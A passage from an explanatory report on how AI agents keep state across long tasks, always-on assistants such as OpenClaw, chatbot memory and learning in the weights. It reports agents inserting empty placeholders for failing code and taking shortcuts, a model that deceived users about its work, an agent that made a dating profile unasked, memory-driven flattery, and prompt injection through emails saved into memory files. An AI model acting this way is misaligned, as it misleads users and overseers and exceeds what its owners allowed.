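Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because an agent with no memory finds out what to do next by seeing what fails. This stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux, which is a single huge task. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini then wrote a test that compiled most of Linux with GCC, an existing compiler, and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler, so each agent had different bugs to work on. Short sessions were enough here only because a person had found a way to divide the work.

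He couldn't remove some limits. Late in the project, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked before. The compiler's programs also run slower than those GCC produces with all its optimisations switched off.

The largest of these projects also had the closest supervision. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. The translation took 11 days in May and cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

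Before any agent translated a file, Sumner spent three hours discussing with Claude how Zig patterns should map to Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then produced a second file, which recorded how long each piece of data in the program must stay in memory. Every agent worked from these two files. After a trial on three files, Sumner ran about 50 workflows, with up to 64 agents at a time. Each workflow went through a list of tasks, such as fixing the roughly 16,000 errors the Rust compiler reported at one stage. One agent fixed a batch, two reviewed it, and one applied the corrections. The work was done when the code passed Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks. The finished version had 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), all of which the team has since fixed.

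Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching. When agents undid each other's work with git commands, he had Claude change the workflow to forbid those commands. When they put empty placeholders in place of code that wouldn't compile, he added a rule for the reviewers. He edited the process and left the code to the agents, but he still intervened, so the agents did not run unattended for the project's full 11 days.

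| Project | Duration | Size | Cost | Sessions and agents | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max tests | Over 24 hours | Unpublished | Unpublished | One session with repeated compaction | Unpublished |
| Cursor's browser | Close to a week | Over 1 million lines | Unpublished | Hundreds of agents, a fresh start each cycle | Set the goal, designed the roles and prompts |
| C compiler | Two weeks | 100,000 lines | Just under $20,000 | 16 agents, nearly 2,000 sessions | Wrote tests and adjusted the harness |
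| Bun in Rust | 11 days | 535,496 lines of Zig to translate | About $165,000 | About 50 workflows, up to 64 agents at once | One engineer watched and corrected the workflows |

All these accounts come from companies that sell coding agents or the models behind them, and nobody publishes the projects that failed. The accounts therefore show what is possible with a good harness, but not how often such projects succeed.

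### Whether newer models still need resets

Anthropic's advice changed within five months. Resets were essential for Sonnet 4.5 because its context anxiety persisted even with compaction. When Anthropic ran the same harness on Opus 4.5, the context anxiety was gone, and the company's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) says the resets "had become dead weight".

Anthropic therefore dropped context resets from its next harness, which it built to produce whole applications from a request of a few sentences. A planner expands the request into a specification, a generator writes the program, and an evaluator clicks through the result as a user would and reports what doesn't work. In the first version, the generator worked in "sprints" of one feature each, but the whole build ran as one continuous session with automatic compaction. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic removed the sprints too. The generator then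 worked coherently for more than two hours on a music production program, in a run that took about four hours and cost $124.

This looks like the trend the forecast describes, in which better models go longer between resets, but the change covers runs of only a few hours. The projects that lasted a week or more used many fresh sessions. Anthropic also didn't publish success rates comparing runs with and without resets. It removed one component at a time and judged the results, which is a sensible way to improve a product but weak evidence about models in general.

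The models also differ in ways that have little to do with memory. Lin found that Opus 4.5, which no longer needed resets in Anthropic's harness, tended to stop early and take shortcuts on Cursor's very long projects, while GPT-5.2 kept its focus better. Cursor still used fresh starts to counter drift, where an agent gradually loses sight of the goal. Eliminating context anxiety wouldn't necessarily prevent drift.

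Martin (2026), in *Unhobbling agent harnesses*, generalizes from Anthropic's experience that, as models improve, builders should remove structure that only made up for older models' weaknesses. His chart of performance against structure is a sketch rather than measured data, but some of Wang's results agree with it. Explicit planning made weaker models more accurate, but mainly cut costs for stronger ones. Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, is more doubtful that better models will solve the problem. He argues that giving clear, consistent instructions without distracting noise will always be hard, as it is between people.

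Even with better memory, agents would still need a fresh context to review work. Anthropic found that agents confidently praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre, and that making a separate evaluator sceptical is far easier than making an agent critical of what it has just written. Sumner's reviewers saw only the changed code, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case they caught a bug that would have freed the same memory twice, in code that compiled and looked plausible. Remembering writing the code would have made them worse reviewers. Companies that want reliable results therefore have a reason to withhold context from some agents, however large context windows become.

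### Surviving crashes and three-week waits

Some tasks last for weeks because the agent is waiting. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026), published on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, gives the example of an agent that keeps a factory's parts in stock. When a part runs low, the agent gets quotes from suppliers, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for the goods. If it needs forty 15-second calls to a model, it runs for ten minutes in 23 days.

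Durable execution is a way of writing software so that a program doesn't have to run without a fault for 23 days to protect those ten minutes of work. The system keeps a record, outside the program, of the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. If the server restarts in the second week, the program runs again from the beginning, but it uses the stored results of completed steps instead of repeating them. It therefore doesn't ask for new quotes or order the parts twice, and it soon returns to waiting for the delivery.

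This protection has a small gap. If the server fails after the supplier accepts the order but before the system records it, the program will place the order again, unless the supplier's system recognises the duplicate. Prakash also warns that durability doesn't guarantee correctness. The supplier may raise the price after the agent has ordered, ask a question, or never reply, and the agent can't learn from the record how to respond.

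Anthropic built something similar for its customers' agents. At first it kept the harness, the session and the agent's working files in one container, so if the container failed, the session was lost. The newer design stores the session as a log outside both the harness and the container. When a harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. Always-on agents need the same protection because their work has no end date.

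Because the log keeps everything, it also lets an agent look up details that compaction removed, such as the remark about the test server. Anthropic argues that this avoids irreversible decisions about what to forget. Wang tested a similar idea and found that models rarely retrieved the deleted material, and that being able to retrieve it did not make them more accurate. An agent needs some sign that a detail is missing before it searches for it, and a summary that omits the test server provides none. Tasks longer than Wang's might give a different result, but Anthropic has published no measurements of its own.

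### A saved task and a remembering model

In the stock example, the task lasts 23 days, but the model retains no memory of it. The same is true of the compiler project, where the code, tests, git history and notes lasted two weeks while each session's context lasted a few hours. One way to tell whether a project depends on the model's memory is to consider replacing the model halfway through. Carlini could have run the next session on a different model or taken over himself, and the project would have lost little beyond the time the newcomer needed to understand it. Cursor already uses different models for different roles in one project. If an agent had spent those two weeks learning the project in its weights, replacing it would have lost that learning.

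The model can use only the part of the record that the harness puts in its context window, so a complete record isn't a memory either. The agents that rewrote Bun produced 690 million tokens of output, and even a million-token context window would hold less than 0.2% of that. A much smaller set of texts, mainly the two guide files, the lists of errors and the test results, shaped the work from one session to the next.

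A long-lasting aim can also be stored in a file. Carlini's loop gave every session the same written instructions, which told the agent to break the problem into pieces and keep going until the result was perfect. The project therefore had one goal for two weeks, although the agents mostly chose the next obvious problem and none of them ran for the whole project. This didn't require a model with a two-week planning horizon. Carlini could have changed the goal for all later sessions by editing the file.

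This is more reassuring than the persistence Herd warns about, because people can read and correct it. But it also spreads mistakes. One wrong rule in Sumner's guides would have misled up to 64 agents at once, so he had agents review both files and then read them himself. Nobody reads a million new lines closely, though anyone could in principle inspect what the agents left behind. Sumner read a good deal of the code and otherwise relied on tests and on checking that the reviewers were catching real faults.

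In *StateHarness*, Zhang (2026) tested whether more organised records help. An agent working on a large codebase writes down its current problem and hypothesis, its findings and decisions, and its remaining work, and the harness condenses these notes into a short working brief. The model's weights stay the same. On one set of linked code changes, agents completed 35.3% of the full chains with the system and 29.4% without it. On another, the share of bugs they fixed rose from 35.1% to 39.5%, but they also broke more tests that had passed before. Better notes therefore didn't stop new changes from breaking working code, a problem Carlini's compiler also had. The results support the claim that persistent state helps with long tasks, though the gains are modest.

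The builders of the longest-running projects therefore tended to keep state in files, tests and version history, and to reset the context window often. Compaction was enough for runs of a few hours and, if OpenAI's account is right, for about a day. The forecast fits these projects well if it means that more information will survive from one session to the next, but poorly if it means that AI systems will have their state wiped less often, because the builders wiped the context thousands of times and the work continued.

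Compilers and translations suit this arrangement unusually well, because a new session can run thousands of ready-made tests to find out what remains to be done. The double-charging bug, however, appears only sometimes, and no test catches it reliably until someone understands the cause. On work like that, the context of a session that has spent six hours ruling things out may contain a good deal that wouldn't make it into written notes, so a company would have more reason to keep the session running.

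## Always-on assistants: OpenClaw and its successors

Watching a mailbox is a task with no end, unlike writing a compiler, which is done when the compiler passes its tests. Assistants that do this kind of ongoing work became popular in early 2026 with OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that connects a language model to its owner's messaging apps, files and accounts, and runs day and night on the owner's computer. If customers pay for persistent state anywhere, they should pay for it in these assistants.

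### How OpenClaw spread

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Warelay. After several name changes, it became OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* calls it the fastest-growing project in the history of GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

GitHub users can star a project, which works like a public bookmark. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenClaw had passed 145,000 stars by early February, a record, and drew two million visitors in its busiest week. It had 247,000 stars on 2 March, and *OpenClaw*, a third-party guide to the program, gives 373,000 for May. Growth slowed from about 25,000 stars a week or more in February to at most 15,000 a week in the spring.

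Anyone can star a project without installing it, and some of the attention came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in the same weeks. Running OpenClaw also took some skill. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to build and secure a personal AI agent with OpenClaw*, users need a machine that stays on, a paid account with a model provider and some comfort with the command line. The stars therefore show that a great many programmers were curious about an always-on assistant, but not how many still used one in the summer.

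### What runs on the owner's machine

Suppose the developer at the online shop installs OpenClaw on an old desktop computer and asks it to watch for customers who report a double charge. A program called the Gateway runs continuously on that computer and passes messages between her phone and a language model such as Claude or Gemini. She writes to the assistant in Telegram or WhatsApp, as she would to a colleague. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, thinks this familiar interface did a lot to win people over to agents.

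The assistant also acts unprompted, because a scheduled wake-up called the heartbeat runs every 30 minutes by default, according to *Core concepts*, another guide to the program. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026), a security paper, explains that the model then receives a special prompt and goes through a short checklist in a file named HEARTBEAT.md. It uses its tools to check whatever the list names, such as the shop's mailbox. If a customer has complained, the assistant messages the developer. If there is nothing to report, she sees no sign that it ran.

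The mechanism is simple enough to rebuild in another harness. Campbell did so in *How I Added an Agentic Heartbeat to Claude Code Using Built-in Tools*, using a timer, a file describing the current situation and a step for deciding whether to act.

On Friday the developer mentions that the payment company's test server is unreliable. The model will lose this remark when the session ends, so the assistant has to write it down. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an experimental study of OpenClaw agents, describes two layers of notes, a daily log and a file named MEMORY.md for facts, preferences and decisions worth keeping. Before compacting a long session, OpenClaw runs an extra, silent turn that prompts the model to save what matters. *Core concepts* adds that a nightly pass copies lasting facts into MEMORY.md. The harness loads that file at the start of a session, along with files describing the owner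 and the assistant's character.

*ZoneClaw* (2026) writes this as

*C*₀ = *W* ∥ *u*

where *C*₀ is the text the model starts with, *W* is the saved files, *u* is the user's message, and ∥ joins one text to the other. On Tuesday the developer therefore talks to an assistant that seems to remember Friday, although only *W* has carried over. It doesn't always work. In the experiments of *Agents of Chaos*, continuity across sessions was "fairly unreliable", though the paper expected rapid improvement.

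The assistant also has standing permissions, which the owner grants once and every later run inherits. Without them, it would have to ask before opening the mailbox and would be of little use while the owner is asleep. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) describes OpenClaw as having full access to the owner's system, with connections to email, financial services and files.

### Asleep most of the time

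Anthropic's November guide for companies that want to build always-on agents describes the same cycle. The agent sleeps until an event starts a session, does the task, saves information about what happened, and goes back to sleep. Anthropic calls each stretch of work a run. If OpenClaw's 48 daily heartbeats took a minute each, the assistant would be awake for 48 minutes a day, or about 3% of the time.

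The guide builds the cycle from five parts, most of which have a rough counterpart in OpenClaw.

| Part | Purpose | Nearest thing in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Event inbox | Holds events until the agent can deal with them | The Gateway, which receives messages |
| Timers | Wake the agent at chosen times | The heartbeat |
| Memory | Carries information from one run to the next | MEMORY.md and the daily logs |
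| Permissions | Limit what the agent may do | Access to the owner's computer and accounts |
| Outbox | Gets the agent's work to the user | A message in Telegram or another app |

The inbox keeps simultaneous events from conflicting or getting lost, a problem that a chatbot doesn't have. If two customers complain in the same second and each email starts the agent directly, the two runs compete and may edit the same payment code, and a crash can erase a complaint before anyone has dealt with it. In Anthropic's design, each source adds its events to a durable list, usually a database table, and a background program takes them from there. The list tracks each event's status and can drop duplicates.

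Cloudflare warns in its documentation on long-running agents that a timer inside a running program disappears when the program hibernates, so builders have to save the schedule in durable storage, as with durable execution. In *Autonomous agents that sleep*, veelenga keeps all lasting state outside the agent, in a controller that starts one short agent turn for each event. The turn ends after returning a line about the result.

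In this design, the model can start from an almost empty context window dozens of times a day, while the user deals with what looks like one assistant all year. The assistant seems continuous because the harness gives the model stored text, which is its only memory of the user. As with the long software projects, more information survives each reset, but the model isn't reset any less often.

OpenClaw resets its model less often than this, because heartbeats run in the same session as the owner's conversation. OpenAI's version, dots, combines the two approaches. ClawBeat's *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (2026) describes a dot as a never-ending chat that hands tasks to separate chats and reports back on them. No context window can hold an endless chat, so OpenAI's software must be summarising or omitting the older parts.

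### What companies sell

Anthropic moved towards this form step by step during 2026. HatchWorks' guide to building with Claude describes two Anthropic products that start work without a person. Cowork Scheduled Tasks repeat a saved request every hour, day or week, and Claude Code Routines start on a schedule, on a signal from other software, or when something changes on GitHub. Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026) reports that on 9 June Anthropic also added schedules to its service for companies that build their own agents.

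Products for individuals followed in September. Meta launched Muse, for adults only, on the 8th (ABC News). Meta's *Introducing Muse* says that each Muse has its own computer and browser, learns from conversations and turns long-term goals into plans. OpenAI introduced dots on the 29th. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a dot has its own cloud computer, connects to more than 4,000 apps, carries context between ChatGPT, Slack and Teams, and asks for approval before sensitive actions. Google sells Gemini Spark, which *Agenti always-on* (Amalfi, 2026) puts in the same category of agents that have their own computer and lasting memory and keep working unobserved. *Nine agents now work while you sleep* (ClawBeat, 2026) also lists products from Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI.

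Most of these companies moved the assistant from the owner's computer to their own servers, so customers don't have to keep a machine running. ClawBeat's *Why We Handed Our Agent’s Infrastructure to Anthropic* (2026) describes a similar burden at Every, a company that reviews AI products and builds its own. Every ran dozens of OpenClaw agents on rented machines, and staff had to watch them constantly, repair crashes and renew expired logins. Conversations reset daily, and overlapping memory systems caused trouble when many people shared the agents. Every replaced these agents with a single one in Slack that runs on Anthropic's service.

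Anthropic attributes the return of always-on agents to the falling cost of long tasks and to models that better understand what a user wants and when to check in. Price matters more for an assistant that wakes on a timer than for one that waits to be asked, because the timer usually wakes it when there is nothing to do. If an assistant reads 10,000 tokens at each of 48 daily heartbeats, it reads 480,000 tokens a day, even when nothing happens.

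These reasons explain September's products better than OpenClaw, which became popular in January on weaker and more expensive models. OpenClaw's users accepted the expense and the crashes, so some of the demand existed before the improvements Anthropic credits. Better models probably made the product good enough for people who wouldn't run a server at home.

Trust may have held the companies back as much as price did. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) notes that dots appeared less than a day after OpenAI held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), that model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done, and OpenAI's executives stressed that dots would run on the older GPT-6 Astra. A user who sleeps through a run has to either rely on the agent's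 account of it or check the results herself.

How the products earn money will also shape them. Dots are only for paying customers at first, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters to expect a mass-market product someday. Muse is free, and Meta plans to take a share of the transactions Muse makes. Meta therefore has a direct reason to want users to give Muse standing permission to spend, but a much weaker reason to care how far ahead Muse plans.

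### What stored memory costs

A language model reads instructions and information as one stream of text, so a hostile email can contain words that the model mistakes for its owner's orders. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In a chatbot without memory, the damage usually ends with the conversation. In an always-on assistant, the model may read the email during a heartbeat, while the owner is asleep, and save part of it as a note. *ZoneClaw* points out that a single write can govern the agent's behaviour in later sessions, because the harness places the saved files before anything the user says.

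OpenClaw's shared session makes this easier. Text that a heartbeat fetches enters the same transcript as the owner's conversation, even though she didn't ask for it and may never have seen it. Starting a fresh session for every heartbeat would block that route but not the one through the memory files. *ZoneClaw* proposes dividing memory into zones to limit what one bad write can affect. OpenClaw's harness already separates memory in a smaller way, by loading MEMORY.md only in private sessions.

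Ordinary mistakes last longer too. Suppose an assistant saves five facts a day and gets one in a hundred wrong. After 30 days its memory has a 78% chance of containing at least one error, and after a year it will have saved about 18 errors. Each can cause further mistakes in every later run that reads it. OpenClaw's files are plain text, so an owner can find and delete a bad line, but she has little reason to look when the heartbeats are silent.

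Standing permissions determine how much harm such an error can do. A wrong note in an assistant that can send email and move money may lose its user a customer or a month's takings, rather than just produce a wrong draft. An agent can also do harm without an attacker. Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up his OpenClaw agent to explore platforms for AI agents, and later found that it had made him a profile on a dating site and was screening matches. He hadn't told it to do this, but each action was within the access he had given it.

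Vendors protect their products mainly by narrowing those permissions. Anthropic's June update keeps passwords and keys in a vault, so the agent can use them without having access to them in readable form. This protects the keys, but an agent that follows instructions in a hostile email can still misuse the accounts they unlock. Requiring approval for sensitive actions helps prevent this, but the agent then has to wake the user or wait until she is back.

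### Restrictions and the makers' replies

In March 2026, Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks, citing leaks, unauthorised deletion of data and excessive energy use. Meanwhile, local governments in several technology centres were announcing measures to build an industry around it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was testing a desktop product based on it.

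Anthropic imposed a different kind of restriction on 4 April, when it stopped OpenClaw from using the login tokens that connect an outside program to a user's account. Campbell writes that this stranded the workflows people had built. Anthropic probably didn't object to scheduled agents as such, since it was offering scheduled runs itself two months later.

One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned on Discord that anyone who couldn't use a command line shouldn't run the program, because they couldn't do so safely. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February and left the project to a foundation, which has since worked on controls for organisations. The documentation for OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) includes pages on trust boundaries, roles, secrets and written policies, and the release itself adds full backups. The foundation also made OpenClaw easier to install for people who can't use a command line.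 But version 2.0, which it released in August, still left the sandbox for untrusted code off by default and stored passwords and keys without encryption.

### Persistence, or fewer instructions?

Users who explain why they like OpenClaw mostly describe work it saves them. A writer for Towards AI complains that with other assistants "every conversation starts from zero" and that re-explaining a project is exhausting. Vermorel, who writes for data professionals, values the heartbeat because it checks for failed tests and urgent client messages without being asked. OpenAI's earlier workspace agents had a similar selling point, handling multi-step jobs "without needing repeated prompts", according to AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces workspace agents in ChatGPT to automate team tasks*.

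These two services need different amounts of memory. The user will have to explain a project again unless the assistant keeps notes that survive a reset. But running the same check every morning without being asked takes only a timer and a checklist, which she can write herself and may leave unchanged for years. An assistant with only a heartbeat could serve Vermorel's use almost completely while forgetting everything after each run.

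The tasks these assistants do support the same conclusion. Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, tried a dot before the launch. It declined an invitation that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer, answered a bookkeeper's questions and helped fill out an insurance form by finding his lease and checking city websites. The insurance form took several steps, but none of these tasks required planning beyond its own completion. They required access to Newton's accounts and some knowledge of his affairs.

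Every's experience is better evidence that people want persistence, because the daily resets were among its reasons for leaving OpenClaw. But it replaced OpenClaw with a service that stores the state outside the model and can replace a failed agent with a new one, rather than looking for a model that would run without a reset.

Customers so far seem to have wanted to give fewer instructions, and persistent notes are one way to make that possible. This would change if assistants became noticeably better with use. OpenAI says that a dot gradually learns its user's preferences, way of thinking and standards of work. In Bronsdon (2026), *The Infrastructure Behind Agents That Run for Months*, Tony Holdstock-Brown, who runs a company that sells infrastructure for agents, reserves the term "long-running" for agents that stay in use for months and accumulate context of their own. A user could retype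 a project description in ten minutes but could not retype a year of small corrections, so they would lose a lot by resetting an assistant that had really learned from those corrections, and would find it hard to switch to a competitor. Whether dots learn that much is uncertain, since they had been on sale for only two months at the start of December.

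## Memory in chat assistants and learning in the weights

Ordinary chatbots have kept information between conversations since 2024, and they do this for far more people than always-on assistants do. OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory serves hundreds of millions of users. Most chatbot requests take seconds or minutes to complete, so companies must have some reason other than long tasks for adding memory to chatbots.

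### From saved facts to background summaries

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives the example of a parent who mentions that her toddler loves jellyfish and later gets a birthday card design with a jellyfish in a party hat. The programmer Simon Willison, writing under the same title, explained that OpenAI had given the model a tool called "bio" for writing notes, and that the software inserted those notes into later conversations.

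This first version saved little unless the user gave a strong cue, and its notes went out of date. In April 2025, ChatGPT also began drawing on all of a paying user's past chats, by default according to VentureBeat. Free users got a lighter version in June. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that rereads past chats and compiles what seems useful. The version that the technology site Thurrott dates to 4 June 2026 also revises old entries, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a record of a past trip after July.

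In August 2025, Claude searched past chats only on request and built no profile of the user, according to BGR's *Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations*. Anthropic later added a summary that it refreshed every 24 hours, then replaced it with short topic files that Claude updates during a chat. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* adds that Cowork, the company's product for delegating office tasks, now uses the same memory when it runs in the cloud. Google's Gemini had a page for saved information before it gained access to past chats. 9to5Google (2025) reported that Google switched this access on by default in selected countries. Google later extended it to all users in Canada, according to its page *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*.

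| Product | Early form | Later form | Default for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | List of saved facts | Background summary of past chats | On |
| Claude | Search of past chats on request | Topic files updated during chats | On |
| Gemini | Saved information | Details drawn from past chats | On where Google offers it |

Suppose the developer at the online shop tells a chatbot that the payment company's test server is unreliable. A model judges the remark worth keeping and extracts it, either during the chat or afterwards, and the software stores it as text under her account. When she asks about failing payment tests a week later, the software retrieves either everything it has stored for her or only what looks relevant, and inserts it into the context window with her question. The model's weights are the same for her as for every other user.

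### Why companies want chatbots to remember

In April 2025 OpenAI told users, "The more you use ChatGPT, the more useful it becomes." If that is true, a user who switches to a competitor has to start again with a chatbot that has no information about them. Memory can therefore earn money by keeping customers, even if no request is long.

Anthropic's behaviour suggests that companies take this obstacle to switching seriously. In March 2026 it gave free users memory, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) attributes to its wish to keep a surge of new consumers. It also made it easier to import memories from other chatbots. According to MacRumors' *Anthropic Adds Free Memory Feature and Import Tool to Lure ChatGPT Users* (2026), the user gives the old chatbot a prompt written by Anthropic to get a list of memories and context from past conversations,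 then copies the answer into Claude.

Claude's users can export their memories too, so a text profile does little to lock customers in. A competitor can copy most of the profile's value in a minute, though it is only a summary and may omit details that a search of the old chats would find.

This motive depends on how long the customer stays and is unrelated to task length, so persistent state could become nearly universal even if long tasks turned out not to need it. The forecast would then be right about memory for the wrong reason, and the spread of memory would not be evidence that planning horizons were growing. Cost is one limit on that spread. OpenAI says it could offer its 2026 system to free users only after cutting the computation needed to serve them about fivefold.

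OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published how many users turn memory off, or whether people who leave it on stay longer. The closest evidence is a Google DeepMind trial, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile from a survey, and a third's received neither.

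People noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot or find it more useful. About 10% of those who started dropped out, with no significant difference between the groups. The dropout result is weak evidence about paying customers, because the researchers paid participants by the hour and gave them a bonus for finishing. Participants also chatted for only five days on assigned topics, so memory had little chance to be useful.

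Memory may have led people to reveal more about themselves. The number of personal details per conversation rose by about 0.16 a day without personalisation and 0.25 a day with memory. This result was exploratory, and people's own reports showed no such difference. If the result holds up, users would gradually give a chatbot with memory more information to store.

### Memory and flattery

A chatbot with information about its user can also more easily tell her what she wants to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked a chatbot whatever they normally would, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers condensed each student's chats into a memory profile. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts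 from a Reddit forum, which had judged the person asking to be in the wrong every time. They counted a response as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

Without context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic responses 30% of the time. In the researchers' regression, a memory profile raised that rate by 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

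The full conversations had much less effect on the same three models, adding 12, 2 and 4 points. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the response, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. If so, companies could reduce flattery by rewording the instruction while keeping memory.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on messages written for invented users, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. Because agreeing with a user is often correct, the study counted agreement as inappropriate only when the user's claim needed correction or challenge. Adding the user's own profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by 6.97 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o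 Mini. Another person's profile had little effect, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the increase.

The average increase fell to 2.42 points when 32,000 tokens of technical conversation separated the profile from the question. A product that inserts a profile at the start of a new chat puts it close to the first question, where the effect is strongest.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher failure rates. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 97.8% on cases where a stored belief might bias the answer, and 53% on cases where an irrelevant memory might intrude. But the researchers searched for cases that made models fail, and counted a case as a failure if any of three attempts went wrong. Under that rule, a model that fails a third of the time, independently on each attempt, would fail about 70% of cases. These rates show how badly memory can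 distort answers, but they are weak evidence of how often it does so in ordinary use.

They tried to fix the problem by giving the model only memories that closely resembled the question. The strictest filter they report cut belief-driven failures from 88% to 14% and eliminated intrusions, but it also raised the rate at which models failed to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%. They got a better balance by instructing the model to judge the relevance of each memory and never to treat the user's opinions as facts.

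The studies show that stored text can change a model's behavior without changing its weights. They provide no evidence that the model plans further ahead, since flattery can please the user immediately.

### Avoiding memory and deleting it

Users can keep a single conversation out of memory by using a temporary chat in ChatGPT or Gemini, or an incognito chat in Claude. ChatGPT users can also choose whether a temporary chat can use existing memories.

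Removing a detail afterwards takes more work. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the user has to delete the saved memory, the chat in which she first mentioned the detail, and any copies in files or connected apps. Choosing "Don't mention this again" leaves the source in place. She also cannot check everything by reading the memory summary, because it may omit details that ChatGPT can still use.

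Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that users can read, edit or delete everything Claude remembers. By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive topics such as health or religion. Deleting a conversation used to remove what Claude had saved from it, but no longer does. The new design makes memory easier to inspect, but information lasts longer unless the user finds and deletes it.

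Memory defaults are more cautious for business customers. Claude's memory is off on Team and Enterprise plans until an administrator turns it on, and turning it off again deletes every member's memories. OpenAI leaves its newer memory off by default in its healthcare product and in regulated workspaces. The share of use that involves memory could therefore grow quickly among individuals and slowly in organisations without either group having made a choice.

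### Patel's case for learning on the job

None of these products changes the model's weights when a user corrects it. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that this failure to learn on the job greatly limits AI's economic value. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools for jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and he rated the models' work five out of ten. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked, but all he could do with a model was rewrite its instructions. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions.

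Better notes may not be enough to replace learning in the weights. Patel had seen models pick up his preferences during a long session, but he doubted that a text summary could preserve them outside software engineering. Even in coding, he found that Claude Code often undid a hard-won optimisation after compaction, because the summary left out the reason for it. A commenter under *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* also saw no clear, large benefit from ChatGPT's 2025 memory. Users had found that it either knew a fact from another chat or didn't, with nothing in between, which suggested to the commenter that it was looking up text.

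Another reply is that more capable models have less to learn on the job. Agents' rapid gains on the Remote Labor Index give this some support, because agents can start each project there with no memory of the last. However, a freelance project comes with a written brief, and Patel was concerned with knowledge that nobody writes down. An editor's sense of which clip will do well may be harder to put in a note than the developer's remark about the test server.

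### Why one model serves everyone

The first obstacle to learning in the weights is forgetting. A neural network stores its skills in overlapping sets of weights, so training on something new can damage what it already does well. One remedy adds a penalty for moving the weights too far. In its simplest form, training minimises

loss on the new material + λ × (distance from the old weights)²

A large λ protects old skills but limits how much the model can learn. Herd thinks such methods have nearly eliminated the problem. That seems optimistic for a model that learns every day, because small losses add up. If each daily update erased 0.1% of an old skill, only about 69% of it would remain after a year.

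Separate weights for each user would also be expensive. The table below assumes a model with a trillion one-byte weights and 100 million users. It also assumes that an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a shared model, is a thousandth of the model's size.

| Stored for each user | Size per user | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A full copy of the weights | 1 terabyte | 100 million terabytes |
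| An adapter | 1 gigabyte | 100,000 terabytes |
| Text notes | 10 kilobytes | 1 terabyte |

The notes for all 100 million users would fit in the space of one copy of the model. Shared weights are also more efficient to run, because a chip can load them once and answer many people together, and the company can send each question to any free machine. Another commenter under Herd's essay argued that personal weights, even as adapters, would tie each user to a particular machine. This overstates the problem, since companies can copy adapters between machines, but loading them still takes time and memory. A large firm whose employees shared one customised model could spread the cost, so learning in the weights may well reach firms before individuals.

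The remaining obstacle is testing, because a safety test result may not hold after the model is updated. If one update in a thousand goes badly wrong, a company that updates one shared model every day should expect a bad update about once every three years, and it can withdraw that update from everyone. At the same rate, a company that updates a million personal models every day should expect a thousand bad updates a day and would have to find them among the rest. Each would harm fewer people, but the company would need a cheap automatic test that catches nearly all of them.

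### Training the shared model on its users

Companies do update shared models with data from their use. OpenAI may train on chats and memories from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but it excludes business accounts by default. This resembles the pooled learning that Drexler expected.

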